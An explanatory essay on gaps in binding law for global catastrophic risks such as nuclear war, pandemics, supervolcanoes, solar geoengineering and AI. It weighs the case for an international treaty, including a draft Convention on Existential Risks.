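# Regulatory gaps for global catastrophic risks and the case for an international treaty to close them

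## What a regulatory gap is and how a treaty reaches national law

Several dangers could kill a large part of humanity, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and, in the view of many researchers, very capable artificial intelligence. States have passed binding laws against some of these dangers, but for others there are only voluntary guidelines or nothing. Writers on the subject call this lack of binding law a regulatory gap, and some want to close it by treaty. *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013) proposed an international regime for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Manfred Kohler's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review, argued for a treaty on existential risks of every kind. Kohler founded the Regulatory Institute,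 which compares legislation across countries and has drafted its own convention.

Put in steps, the argument is this:

1. Some risks threaten people everywhere, whichever country the trouble starts in.
2. National law often fails to cover these risks.
3. A single state has too little reason to legislate alone, because it pays the full cost of its rule and receives only a fraction of the safety.
4. A treaty can change that calculation, by tying each state's rule to the rules of the others and by attaching a cost to staying out.
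5. States should therefore conclude a treaty that obliges them to legislate.

### The risks

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of humanity or the drastic and permanent destruction of its prospects. A global catastrophic risk has a lower threshold, which *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets at the plausible loss of 10% or more of the world's population, currently over 800 million people.

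The 10% threshold is a convention. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, list alternatives as low as 10 million deaths and as high as a quarter of humanity. Hardly any event in history meets the 10% threshold, so legislators who want to count past cases before acting will find almost none. Covid-19 falls short, with 7 million or perhaps 20 million deaths, as does the 1918 influenza, which killed about 5.4% of humanity on the highest estimate Sundaram and Mani cite.

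Law regulates conduct, so the argument for a treaty relies mostly on risks that people create. Beckstead and Ord also think these risks are larger than natural ones. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and if the chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been under 2%. This is weaker evidence of low natural risk than it appears, because only a species that survived can make the inference. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than one century, and President Kennedy later put the chance of war with Russia during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

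### Three kinds of gap

A regulatory gap exists where the law should address a risk but does not. Sometimes there is no rule. Rhodes and Kemp count solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by such means as spraying sulphates into the high atmosphere, among the largely or completely neglected hazards. In other cases a rule exists but has the wrong scope, as when a safety statute covers a list of known pathogens and a laboratory builds one that is not on the list. A rule can also be sound but unenforced. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright but has no inspectors.

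A missing rule needs a new statute, a rule with the wrong scope needs an amendment, and an unenforced rule needs staff, money and penalties. A treaty that only requires parliaments to legislate does not help a country that passed its statute years ago but never hired inspectors to enforce it.

Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) traces missing and ill-fitting rules from railways to in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and sorts the problems into four types: a new activity may need its own law, lawyers may not know how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared. Only in the first type is a law missing, and such cases may be the minority. A reviewer who applied a version of her scheme to AI in the United States found fifty gaps in the academic literature and classed only 12% of them as novel challenges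 that compel government action, according to the summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*. This is one person's classification, and perhaps few of the fifty gaps concern catastrophic risk, but it is a reason not to treat every complaint about outdated law as proof that no law exists.

### When missing law is a defect

Finding no statute on a subject does not prove that there should be one. Official guides to regulation start with the problem and the case for acting on it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asks governments to describe the nature and extent of the problem, preferably in numbers, and then to state their goal and set out the existing rules. The Asian Productivity Organization's *A Regulatory Policy Toolkit to Improve Productivity* (2024) has officials ask whether there is a case for any intervention, then whether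 government should be the one to do it, then which intervention would work best, and only after that what form of regulation they need. Executive Order 12866 in the United States also tells agencies to start by identifying the problem and assessing its significance. According to the Mercatus Center's *Ten Principles for Better Regulation*, this principle rules out regulation by anecdote.

Catastrophic risks fit such tests badly, because nobody can measure the frequency of events that have hardly ever happened. Sundaram and Mani report two estimates for volcanoes. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an eruption destroying humanity's long-term potential this century at 1 in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani argued that the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation may be as high as 1 in 6. These are different events, so a regulator first has to decide which one belongs in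 the calculation.

Some critics think the necessary law already exists. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that tort (the law of compensation for harm), contract and criminal law can govern new inventions as they governed old ones, and that legislatures should seldom add special statutes. His AI examples include defamation by language models, deep fakes and manipulative interface design. The argument is strong for cases like these, where the victim survives and can sue.

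Tort and criminal law protect much less well against a catastrophe. A court can award damages only against a defendant who can pay, and no company could pay more than a small fraction of the damages for a disaster that killed hundreds of millions. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a firm, a larger one does not increase what the firm expects to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit stops working for the largest harms. Kolt (2024) similarly argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause. Criminal law applies to poisoners and terrorists, but mostly after the act, and it does not specify which precautions an honest laboratory should take. The critic has a stronger argument when it comes to existing safety law. There is no gap where a licensing regime covers the dangerous activity and is enforced, so a treaty advocate has to check each hazard separately.

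Dickinson's other complaint is that early regulation forces regulators to guess where a technology is going. Their rules may lock in early designs and protect the incumbents who helped write the rules, and agencies then find them too laborious to revise. The investor Martin Casado, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), would depart from the existing regime only once people understand what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems.

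Much safety law was written after something went wrong, and that approach has a respectable record, but Beckstead and Ord point out that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, add that the institutional capacity to govern well takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may run out of time to prepare. Both arguments support inexpensive measures that leave room to change course, such as reporting duties and trained inspectors, but neither shows that a detailed ban is wise today. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) takes a similar approach, with periodic revision as the default and separate planning for extreme outcomes.

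Adam Thierer, a committed sceptic of early regulation, favours soft law (guidelines and pledges that bind nobody) for most new technology. But he grants in a post for the Technology Liberation Front blog that genuine existential threats will still need hard law. He also complains that people call risks "existential" when they are not. That complaint is fair, and it means that the choice of threshold needs to be justified.

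The worry about timing applies more to treaties than to statutes, because a parliament can amend its own act within a session, while a treaty amendment may need approval from dozens of states. One answer is the framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and creates institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. The Regulatory Institute goes further, arguing that because negotiations take years, states should have a general convention ready before the next risk appears.

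With some hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, there is nobody to regulate. Rhodes and Kemp found that asteroids are detected and monitored reasonably well, thanks mostly to space agencies and scientists who share data through a UN committee, but that there is much less preparation for an impact. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes between preventing a catastrophe, responding before it grows, and being resilient enough to outlast it. Bans contribute mainly to prevention, but law can also require governments to prepare. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, for example, requires officials to assess such risks and account for them in national disaster planning. For asteroids and volcanoes, the gap is the lack of a duty to plan and spend, which a treaty modelled on weapons bans would not address.

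### Why states legislate too little

Suppose the gap is real and a good rule is available. Why would a sensible government not adopt it?

In a simple model, twenty equal states each choose whether to adopt a rule that costs the adopting state 2 and cuts the world's expected losses by 10. The states share that benefit equally, so each gains 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 whenever any state adopts the rule. If *k* other states have adopted it, a state's net gain is 0.5(*k* + 1) − 2 if it also adopts the rule and 0.5*k* if it does not.

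| Other states with the rule | Result if this state adopts | Result if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 19 | 8 | 9.5 |

Adopting the rule leaves a state 1.5 worse off in every row. Twenty governments that each reason correctly will therefore pass no rule and gain nothing, although each would be 8 better off if all legislated. A state free rides when it benefits from the safety of other states' rules without adopting its own. Economists call that safety a global public good, and Beckstead and Ord note that even a large country acting in its citizens' interest may underinvest in it. In this example, a state with a quarter of the world's stake would gain 2.5 from a rule that cost 2, so it would act alone, but it would turn down a rule that cost 3, even though the world as a whole would be 7 better off.

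The example optimistically assumes that governments weigh costs and benefits for the whole nation. Beckstead and Ord observe that the costs of such rules fall on particular industries and on regulators, while the benefits are scattered, largely invisible and often go to people not yet born. The legal scholar Buzbee adds that when many regulators could act on a problem, none is likely to be blamed for ignoring it, and the others may undo the work of any that does act.

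In a variant of this example, the twenty rules together still bring each state 10, but only if every state has the rule. Dangerous pathogens are the natural case, because one can escape from a single careless country and spread to the rest. If all twenty states adopt the rule, each still gains 8. If nineteen adopt it and one does not, the nineteen lose 2 each and the twentieth breaks even.

A state that expects universal adoption no longer has a reason to free ride, because it does best by adopting too, but it may doubt that the others will comply. Adopting is worthwhile only if the chance that all nineteen others comply is above 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If each complies independently with probability 90%, the chance that all do is only about 14%, and the prudent choice is to save the money. Each must be about 92% likely to comply before adopting is worthwhile. Verification and help for weak administrations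 do more good here than penalties, because a state that fails to comply may be willing but unable. Kohler describes such states when he writes that some governments will be slow or ineffective and that others will refuse assistance out of pride.

Real states are not equal, and some dispute the benefits altogether. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will agree in advance not to develop its AI capabilities while its adversaries advance theirs. In the example, such a state puts the cost of the rule above 10, so it loses even when everyone complies. Promising that others will join cannot persuade it. A treaty would have to change the state's estimate of the risk, lower the cost or offer something else in exchange. R Street does accept that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses.

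### From signature to statute

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Governments first negotiate and sign a text, but for most large treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out the terms. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state formally accepts the treaty's duties by ratifying it. Many constitutions require a parliamentary vote before ratification, and in the United States the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

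A treaty does not bind the states that ratify it until it enters into force, which usually requires a fixed number of ratifications. In the free-riding example, if the treaty takes effect only with its tenth member, no government has to fear complying alone, and each of the ten then gains 3. A condition that is too demanding can keep a treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, several of which have never ratified it.

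States can also limit or end their obligations under a treaty. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or alters a provision for itself. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that contradict the treaty's purpose, and some treaties allow none. Many treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few reservations or withdrawals are tolerable when each additional member adds to safety, but a single one may reopen the regulatory gap when safety depends on every state.

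A treaty in force creates duties between states. Whether it also binds a company or a laboratory depends on each country's constitution. The Netherlands applies suitable treaty provisions directly, and they override conflicting statutes. The United Kingdom, India and Canada generally need an act of the legislature before a treaty changes anyone's rights or duties under domestic law. United States courts apply some treaties directly and others only after Congress has passed implementing legislation, the national law that carries out a treaty.

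This difference between legal systems has a limited effect for catastrophic risks. A treaty that requires states to criminalise an activity seldom sets the prison term or creates and funds an inspectorate, so even a Dutch court could hardly convict anyone until parliament had passed a law. A state also cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to meet its obligations to the other parties. A government that ratifies the treaty but does not pass the necessary statute is in breach, though it may face no consequences.

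Treaties sometimes lead a very large number of jurisdictions to pass laws on the same topic. The Regulatory Institute compared the topics of legislation across more than 1,000 jurisdictions, including provinces and federal states, and found very few that all of them covered. Some were ancient, such as penal law. Money laundering was a modern exception, and the institute credits international conventions with spreading laws against it to almost every jurisdiction. An intergovernmental task force also adds pressure by publishing lists of countries with lax controls, which banks then treat warily. The comparison counts statutes, so it does not show whether the laws against money laundering are used.

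A treaty can put pressure on a legislature in several ways:

- It can contain an express duty to legislate, for instance to make a certain act a crime, which leaves a government less room to claim that existing law will do.
- It can require regular reports on national measures and have other parties or experts review them, so that a missing statute becomes a public embarrassment.
- It can restrict trade with states that stay out or cheat. In the free-riding example any penalty above 1.5 makes adoption the better choice.
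- It can supply model laws, training and money, which count for most where a ministry is willing but has nobody to draft the bill.
- It can give courts something to work with. Judges may read domestic statutes in the light of a treaty or, where the constitution allows, order the government to comply, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in 2019 when it relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to uphold an order for deeper emission cuts.

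## Which catastrophic risks lack binding law

The fullest list of regulatory gaps for global catastrophic risks is a survey that Rhodes and Kemp wrote in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that publishes reports on catastrophic risk. They republished it in 2024 without updating it, so parts of it are out of date.

The survey covers eight hazards: nuclear war, climate change, pandemics together with biological and chemical weapons, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, solar geoengineering, AI, and risks not yet identified. For each, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the institutions that deal with it. They included voluntary guidelines, networks of scientists, campaign groups and companies as well as treaties and UN bodies, because some hazards have little else. They then recorded what the arrangements cover and leave out, and graded the gaps by size and urgency.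 The survey treats inequality and ecological collapse separately, as conditions that make societies more vulnerable to any disaster.

Two researchers assigned the grades by judgement, and they describe their maps as representative rather than exhaustive. The maps also cover only international arrangements, which matters more for the treaty argument because many countries may have domestic laws regulating a hazard that looks neglected on them. Each gap therefore also needs to be checked against national statutes.

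The best-known catastrophic risks, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and infectious disease, are each covered by major treaties, but this law works poorly, and most of the treaties lack a way of making states comply. There is little or no law on supervolcanoes, solar geoengineering, the most dangerous uses of AI, or unknown risks. No central body coordinates the response to catastrophic risks or looks out for new ones.

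The table brings their list up to late 2026 and gives the kind of gap for each hazard.

| Hazard | Main instruments | Gap in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | No binding limit on the size of any arsenal since New START expired |
| Climate change | UN climate convention; Paris Agreement | Weak enforcement; no rule for abrupt or extreme change |
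| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | International Health Regulations; the two weapons conventions; Pandemic Agreement (not in force) | Weak enforcement, above all for biological weapons |
| Asteroid impact | No treaty; two expert networks under a UN committee | No rule on deflection or preparedness, though detection works well |
| Supervolcanic eruption | No treaty; networks of scientists | No rule on monitoring, data sharing or preparedness |
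| Solar geoengineering | 1976 environmental modification convention; 2010 biodiversity decision | Wrong scope in the convention; the decision does not bind |
| Catastrophic AI | No worldwide treaty; some regional and national laws | No worldwide rule |
| Unknown risks | Voluntary UN framework on disasters | No rule |

The AI entry is the most out of date. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp wrote that no international law directly governed the development of highly capable AI, and that companies and researchers were filling the gap. There is still no worldwide treaty, but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and other jurisdictions have also passed laws. The pandemic entry predates both Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in 2025. Rhodes and Kemp also criticized the Paris Agreement for never mentioning fossil fuels. The UN climate conference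 of November 2026 ended without its main decision after the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that also left them out, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The law on nuclear weapons is weaker now than it was in 2019.

### Nuclear weapons after New START

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so its limits no longer bind either country, but it had stopped working properly well before then. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia later suspended the treaty, saying that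 the United States wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on it, as the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) recounts.

In the month New START expired, the Arms Control Association found no active negotiations on new limits (*The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked, which would have run out in August. Moscow says it offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, but got no answer, according to a Vietnamese-language VietNamNet report, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

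Governments disagree about who should take part in a new treaty. President Trump called New START badly negotiated and wants a replacement that includes China. China replies that its arsenal is much smaller and that it is too early to join. Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account, while France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. The question was still open ahead of a November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, where the American, Chinese and Russian leaders were due to meet.

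The end of New START removed limits on two of the nine nuclear-armed states, which the treaty had allowed to deploy 3,100 strategic warheads between them. Rhodes and Kemp had already judged that decades of reductions left enough weapons for a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail around the world. The treaty mainly helped by making each side's forces predictable to the other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* counts this predictability among the main benefits of arms control, along with avoiding costly build-ups. Predictability lowers the chance of a war by miscalculation but does little to reduce the damage if a war happens anyway.

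Other nuclear treaties remain in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but it sets no limit on warheads and no deadline. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A general treaty requiring parliaments to legislate would change little about nuclear risk, because governments own the weapons themselves and lack a limit that rival states will accept and can verify.

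### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

No treaty deals specifically with asteroid impacts. Countries instead coordinate through two bodies that the UN's committee on outer space set up. The International Asteroid Warning Network pools observations from telescopes around the world and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together about 20 space agencies, which begin studying ways to deflect an asteroid when it is more than 50 metres wide and has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years.

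Both bodies faced their first real case in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had reported an asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024, and by 29 January astronomers put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at 1.3%. The UN's space office notified every member state. The estimate rose to 3.1% as more observations came in, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February, the Global Challenges Foundation reports. Three centres calculated the odds independently, and the planning group correctly decided that it was too early to design a mission.

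Free riding does little harm to asteroid defence, because a country with a large enough stake will act alone. NASA pays for much of the work, and the data are useful even if other countries do nothing differently. Astronomers have found more than 96% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, which are large enough that an impact could alter the global climate. In 2022 NASA also tested deflection by striking a small asteroid with a spacecraft, which shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes.

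A treaty could still fill a few gaps in asteroid defence. The asteroid 2024 YR4 was about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe, and it tested only the warning system, not the response. No state has a duty to launch a deflection mission. The zone where 2024 YR4 might have landed stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia, and a partly successful mission could have moved the impact from one country to another. A mission that needed a nuclear explosive would conflict with the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in space. Rhodes and Kemp add that the system depends on a few partners and would suffer if a major one left. The networks have done their main job despite these problems, so asteroids are a poor argument for an urgent treaty.

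Supervolcanoes receive far less attention than their frequency justifies. Rhodes and Kemp cite a rate of about one supereruption every 17,000 years, compared with one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years. No international organisation has a mandate to manage the risk, although a professional association links 80 volcano observatories in 33 countries. Countries use different alert levels, and some dangerous sites lack adequate monitoring. Contributors to a shared database of volcanic unrest may withhold new data for two years. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, describes supereruptions as a threat to humankind in the overview of its geological hazards programme, but Rhodes and Kemp found no work on them in the programme itself.

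The case for a treaty on supervolcanoes is strongest for monitoring and data sharing, because one country's early warning protects all the others. It is weaker for food reserves against several years of poor harvests, because a country that stores grain keeps most of the benefit and so already has a reason to store it.

The same reserves would help after a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact, which could also darken the sky. Rhodes and Kemp therefore recommend general preparedness as the best answer to unknown risks too. The UN's disaster framework, which runs from 2015 to 2030, is voluntary and deals mostly with smaller natural hazards.

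### Solar geoengineering and the law around it

The most discussed method of solar geoengineering is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, where they would send a small fraction of sunlight back into space, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, for example, cooled the world by roughly 0.5°C for about two years (Hester and Segall, 2026, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*). The technique would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would continue to acidify.

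The particles used in solar geoengineering fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so whoever starts has to keep spraying. If the spraying stopped abruptly after decades of rising emissions, the warming it had masked would arrive within a few years. Researchers call this termination shock, and it is the technology's clearest route to a catastrophe, because crops and ecosystems would have little time to adjust. Uneven changes in rainfall are another concern. Rhodes and Kemp list solar geoengineering as a potential global catastrophe but do not estimate how likely that is. The risk comes from very large, long-running programmes, not from experiments that release a few kilograms.

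Rhodes and Kemp found that binding international law covers almost no activity in this field, whether research, deployment or maintaining a programme once it has begun. Several existing rules come close to covering these activities.

The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) followed American attempts to use the weather as a weapon in the Vietnam War. It forbids military or other hostile use of techniques that deliberately change natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe and the victim is another party to the convention. It would therefore prohibit spraying the stratosphere to ruin a rival's harvest, but not spraying to cool the planet, even if the same harvest failed as a side effect. The preamble also welcomes peaceful uses. Rhodes and Kemp credit ENMOD with curbing research into weather modification, since American work had declined sharply by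 1979, but the end of the war may also have contributed to the decline.

Campaigners often cite a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity as a moratorium on geoengineering. In paragraph 8(w), the parties opposed any climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have considered the risks. They exempted small studies in a controlled setting, provided that the researchers need specific data and have assessed possible environmental harm beforehand.

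The wording is strong, but the paragraph is part of a list of guidance that the decision only invites governments to consider. Such decisions are not binding, however strict, and the convention has no means of enforcing them. The United States, one of the countries most able to develop the technology, never joined the convention. The parties reaffirmed the 2010 decision in 2016 and asked for more research. They took up the subject again in Yerevan in October 2026, according to Roguski (2026), in *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity*. Roguski is an activist hostile to such UN negotiations, and he was writing before the meeting ended. He reports that African and Pacific island states wanted to close loopholes, while oil producers and supporters of the technology opposed any text that would prohibit national research funding.

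That leaves customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states because states treat them as law. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control. In practice this is a duty of due diligence, so a government that allowed reckless spraying could breach it. A country that sued would have to show that the spraying caused a failed monsoon, rather than chance or global warming. The defendant could reply that the harm would have been greater without the spraying. The court can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgment might come years after the damage. Rhodes and Kemp doubt that custom would deter deployment, or even small field tests.

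Researchers at the University of Amsterdam take a stricter view. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which states should act against serious risks before the science is certain, amounts to a rule of non-use. This is compatible with Rhodes and Kemp's doubts, because a legal principle can count against deployment without giving anyone the power to stop it.

Solar geoengineering may also be cheap enough for one state to do too much of it. Economists call this the free-driver problem, in contrast to free riding, where states do too little. Suppose spraying costs the state that does it 2 units, twelve of twenty states (including that one) gain 3 each from cooler weather, and the other eight lose 5 each because their rains fail. The spraying state comes out 1 ahead, while the world is 6 worse off.

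If nineteen states ratified a non-use treaty but a twentieth stayed out and wanted to spray, the treaty would fail unless the nineteen imposed a penalty of more than 1. Getting the few states capable of deployment to join a treaty on this subject therefore matters more than getting a large membership.

The UN Environment Assembly, the UN's main environmental forum, has twice failed to agree even to study geoengineering. In 2019 Switzerland and several partners asked it for an assessment of the technology and its governance, but they withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts. Governments did not reach consensus, partly because African and other governments feared that such a group would make the technology seem respectable and wanted language against its use.

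### National bans and private companies

National law on solar geoengineering is patchy. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would prohibit experiments after an American start-up released balloons there without permission. In the United States, a 1972 federal law requires people who modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency cannot forbid it. According to Hester and Segall, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in February 2026 that 78% of the initial reports contained at least one error, and found that the forms had no place for solar geoengineering. A 2023 White House framework set out unenforceable principles for research.

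Hester and Segall count 133 bills introduced in 38 American states since 2023 that would prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Most failed, but Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Republicans have proposed similar bans in Congress. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) tracks both the state and federal bills. Some support for the bans comes from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind ordinary aircraft contain toxic chemicals sprayed on purpose.

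Violating the Florida law is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. The law also requires public airports to report monthly on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment. The state has recorded no violations. Hester and Segall call the effort a waste because nobody had ever tried the banned activity in Florida, but a ban on a future danger would show no violations even if it worked perfectly. A stronger objection is that particles in the stratosphere spread around the globe, so a company that cannot launch from Florida can launch from another state or from a ship and change Florida's skies just as much.

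Hester and Segall also warn that many of the bills could apply to a scientist who only runs a climate model. That may be true of some failed bills, but the Tennessee statute applies to releasing substances into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight" (quoted in SRM360, 2025), which running a model does not involve. Florida's text is similar. It is less clear whether these laws cover small outdoor tests. A researcher who releases particles to see how they spread does not intend to change the temperature, but might worry that a prosecutor would disagree.

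According to Hester and Segall, a small but growing number of private actors are exploring geoengineering without clear legal authority. At least one start-up has released sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from it but has issued no rules on the practice. Another company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland in November 2026.

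Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly appear to pursue the technology for strategic advantage as well as for its effect on the climate, while governance lags behind. If she is right, the free-driver problem becomes harder to solve, because a state that values the capability itself will be reluctant to give it up even if others promise to do the same.

### Non-use or supervised research

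Most people who want rules for solar geoengineering agree that nobody should deploy it now, but they disagree about research. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes even exploring it as a climate policy option, and asks governments to refuse public funding, outdoor experiments and patents as well as deployment. Its supporters doubt that any institution could fairly decide how much to cool the planet, because some countries would lose from the change. They also fear that research creates companies and laboratories with an interest in deployment, and gives governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly.

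Hester and Segall propose permits instead of a ban. Their model statute would prohibit large outdoor releases without a permit but let supervised research continue. A state could suspend its own rules if the federal government later adopted equivalent ones. They argue that a blanket ban leaves authorities unable to demand monitoring or disclosure, and that knowledge about geoengineering will matter if the climate deteriorates badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* also argues that early bans would remove a tool that might save many lives.

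Much depends on whether research makes deployment more likely. It could do so by making the technology cheaper and more familiar, but it could also reveal side effects that put governments off, or give countries the evidence to object when another starts to spray. Nobody has good data on which effect is stronger. Even a small test can meet strong opposition. A British project planned to test a delivery system in 2011 but collapsed after a public backlash.

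A non-use agreement addresses the right activity, but it would mostly attract governments that had no plans to deploy. A permit system gives officials information and some control over companies, but a state permit has no effect on a programme that a foreign government runs. For termination shock, the missing rules concern who may stop a programme once it has started, how quickly they may do so, and who takes over if the operator collapses. Rhodes and Kemp noted that no binding law covers the maintenance of a programme, and neither a ban on deployment nor a permit for research would provide one.

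A treaty limited to the points both camps agree on might be easier to conclude. States could promise not to deploy without international approval and to report all outdoor releases, while they continue to argue about research funding. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) provides four scenarios set in 2036 that policymakers can use to test proposed arrangements and prepare for the harder decisions.

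### Laws on catastrophic risk as a class

A legislature can pass a law on catastrophic risk in general instead of regulating hazards one at a time. The leading example is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which is based on a proposal by Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat. *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, presents the Act's risk assessment as a model and finds that no government has yet made a systematic effort to understand such risks.

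The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, in the wording quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*. The Act sets no numerical threshold like the 10% that Rhodes and Kemp use, so officials have more room to decide what counts. Its definition of existential risk is narrower than Beckstead and Ord's because it leaves out a permanent collapse that some people survive.

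The Act places two main duties on the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, as Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) explain in the resulting assessment. The Secretary must also add an annex to each of the federal government's operational plans for disasters. Under the U.S. Code, the annex must include a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, working with state and local governments and companies, and encouraging people to prepare for themselves. The Act does not require laboratories to take precautions or companies to stop dangerous projects.

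Van Abel and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the overall risk had increased in recent years and would probably increase further over the next decade, though they did not expect the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes to rise. The increase therefore comes from hazards that people cause or make worse. Rules on conduct could help with these hazards, but the Act contains none. The six hazards do not include solar geoengineering, which has almost no binding law of its own.

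While the original bill was before the Senate, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* urged officials to update and test their plans regularly. That takes experienced staff, and FEMA has since lost many employees, some through voluntary departure programmes in 2025. GAO, the congressional auditor, had already added the agency's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk problems in government in February 2025.

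## The draft Convention on Existential Risks

The US act of 2022 covers catastrophic risks as a class, but it places duties only on American officials. The Regulatory Institute has drafted a similarly broad treaty that would bind states, the Convention on Existential Risks, and has published the preliminary text for comment. Manfred Kohler, the Institute's founder, described how such a treaty could work in The Regulatory Review in June 2020. His article is only an outline, so the draft itself may settle points he leaves open.

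### Four steps and a sanction clause

Kohler starts from the fact that real power lies with national governments. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency coordinate states but often lack the authority to make one of them act. He therefore proposes a treaty with unusually strong enforcement, in four steps:

1. A panel of experts or of state representatives identifies urgent existential risks by a qualified majority, which means a share of the votes above one half, such as two-thirds.
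2. Every party must counter those risks within its own territory.
3. A party that cannot do so alone must ask other parties for help.
4. If a party refuses to act, the others may use every necessary and lawful means to compel it.

A risk counts as urgent if delay quickly makes it harder to reduce or prepare for, or if people are about to lose the ability to manage it. The outline also treats states that are unable to act differently from those that refuse. A government that admits it has lost control of a laboratory gets help and faces pressure only if it refuses to act, so it has less reason to hide the problem.

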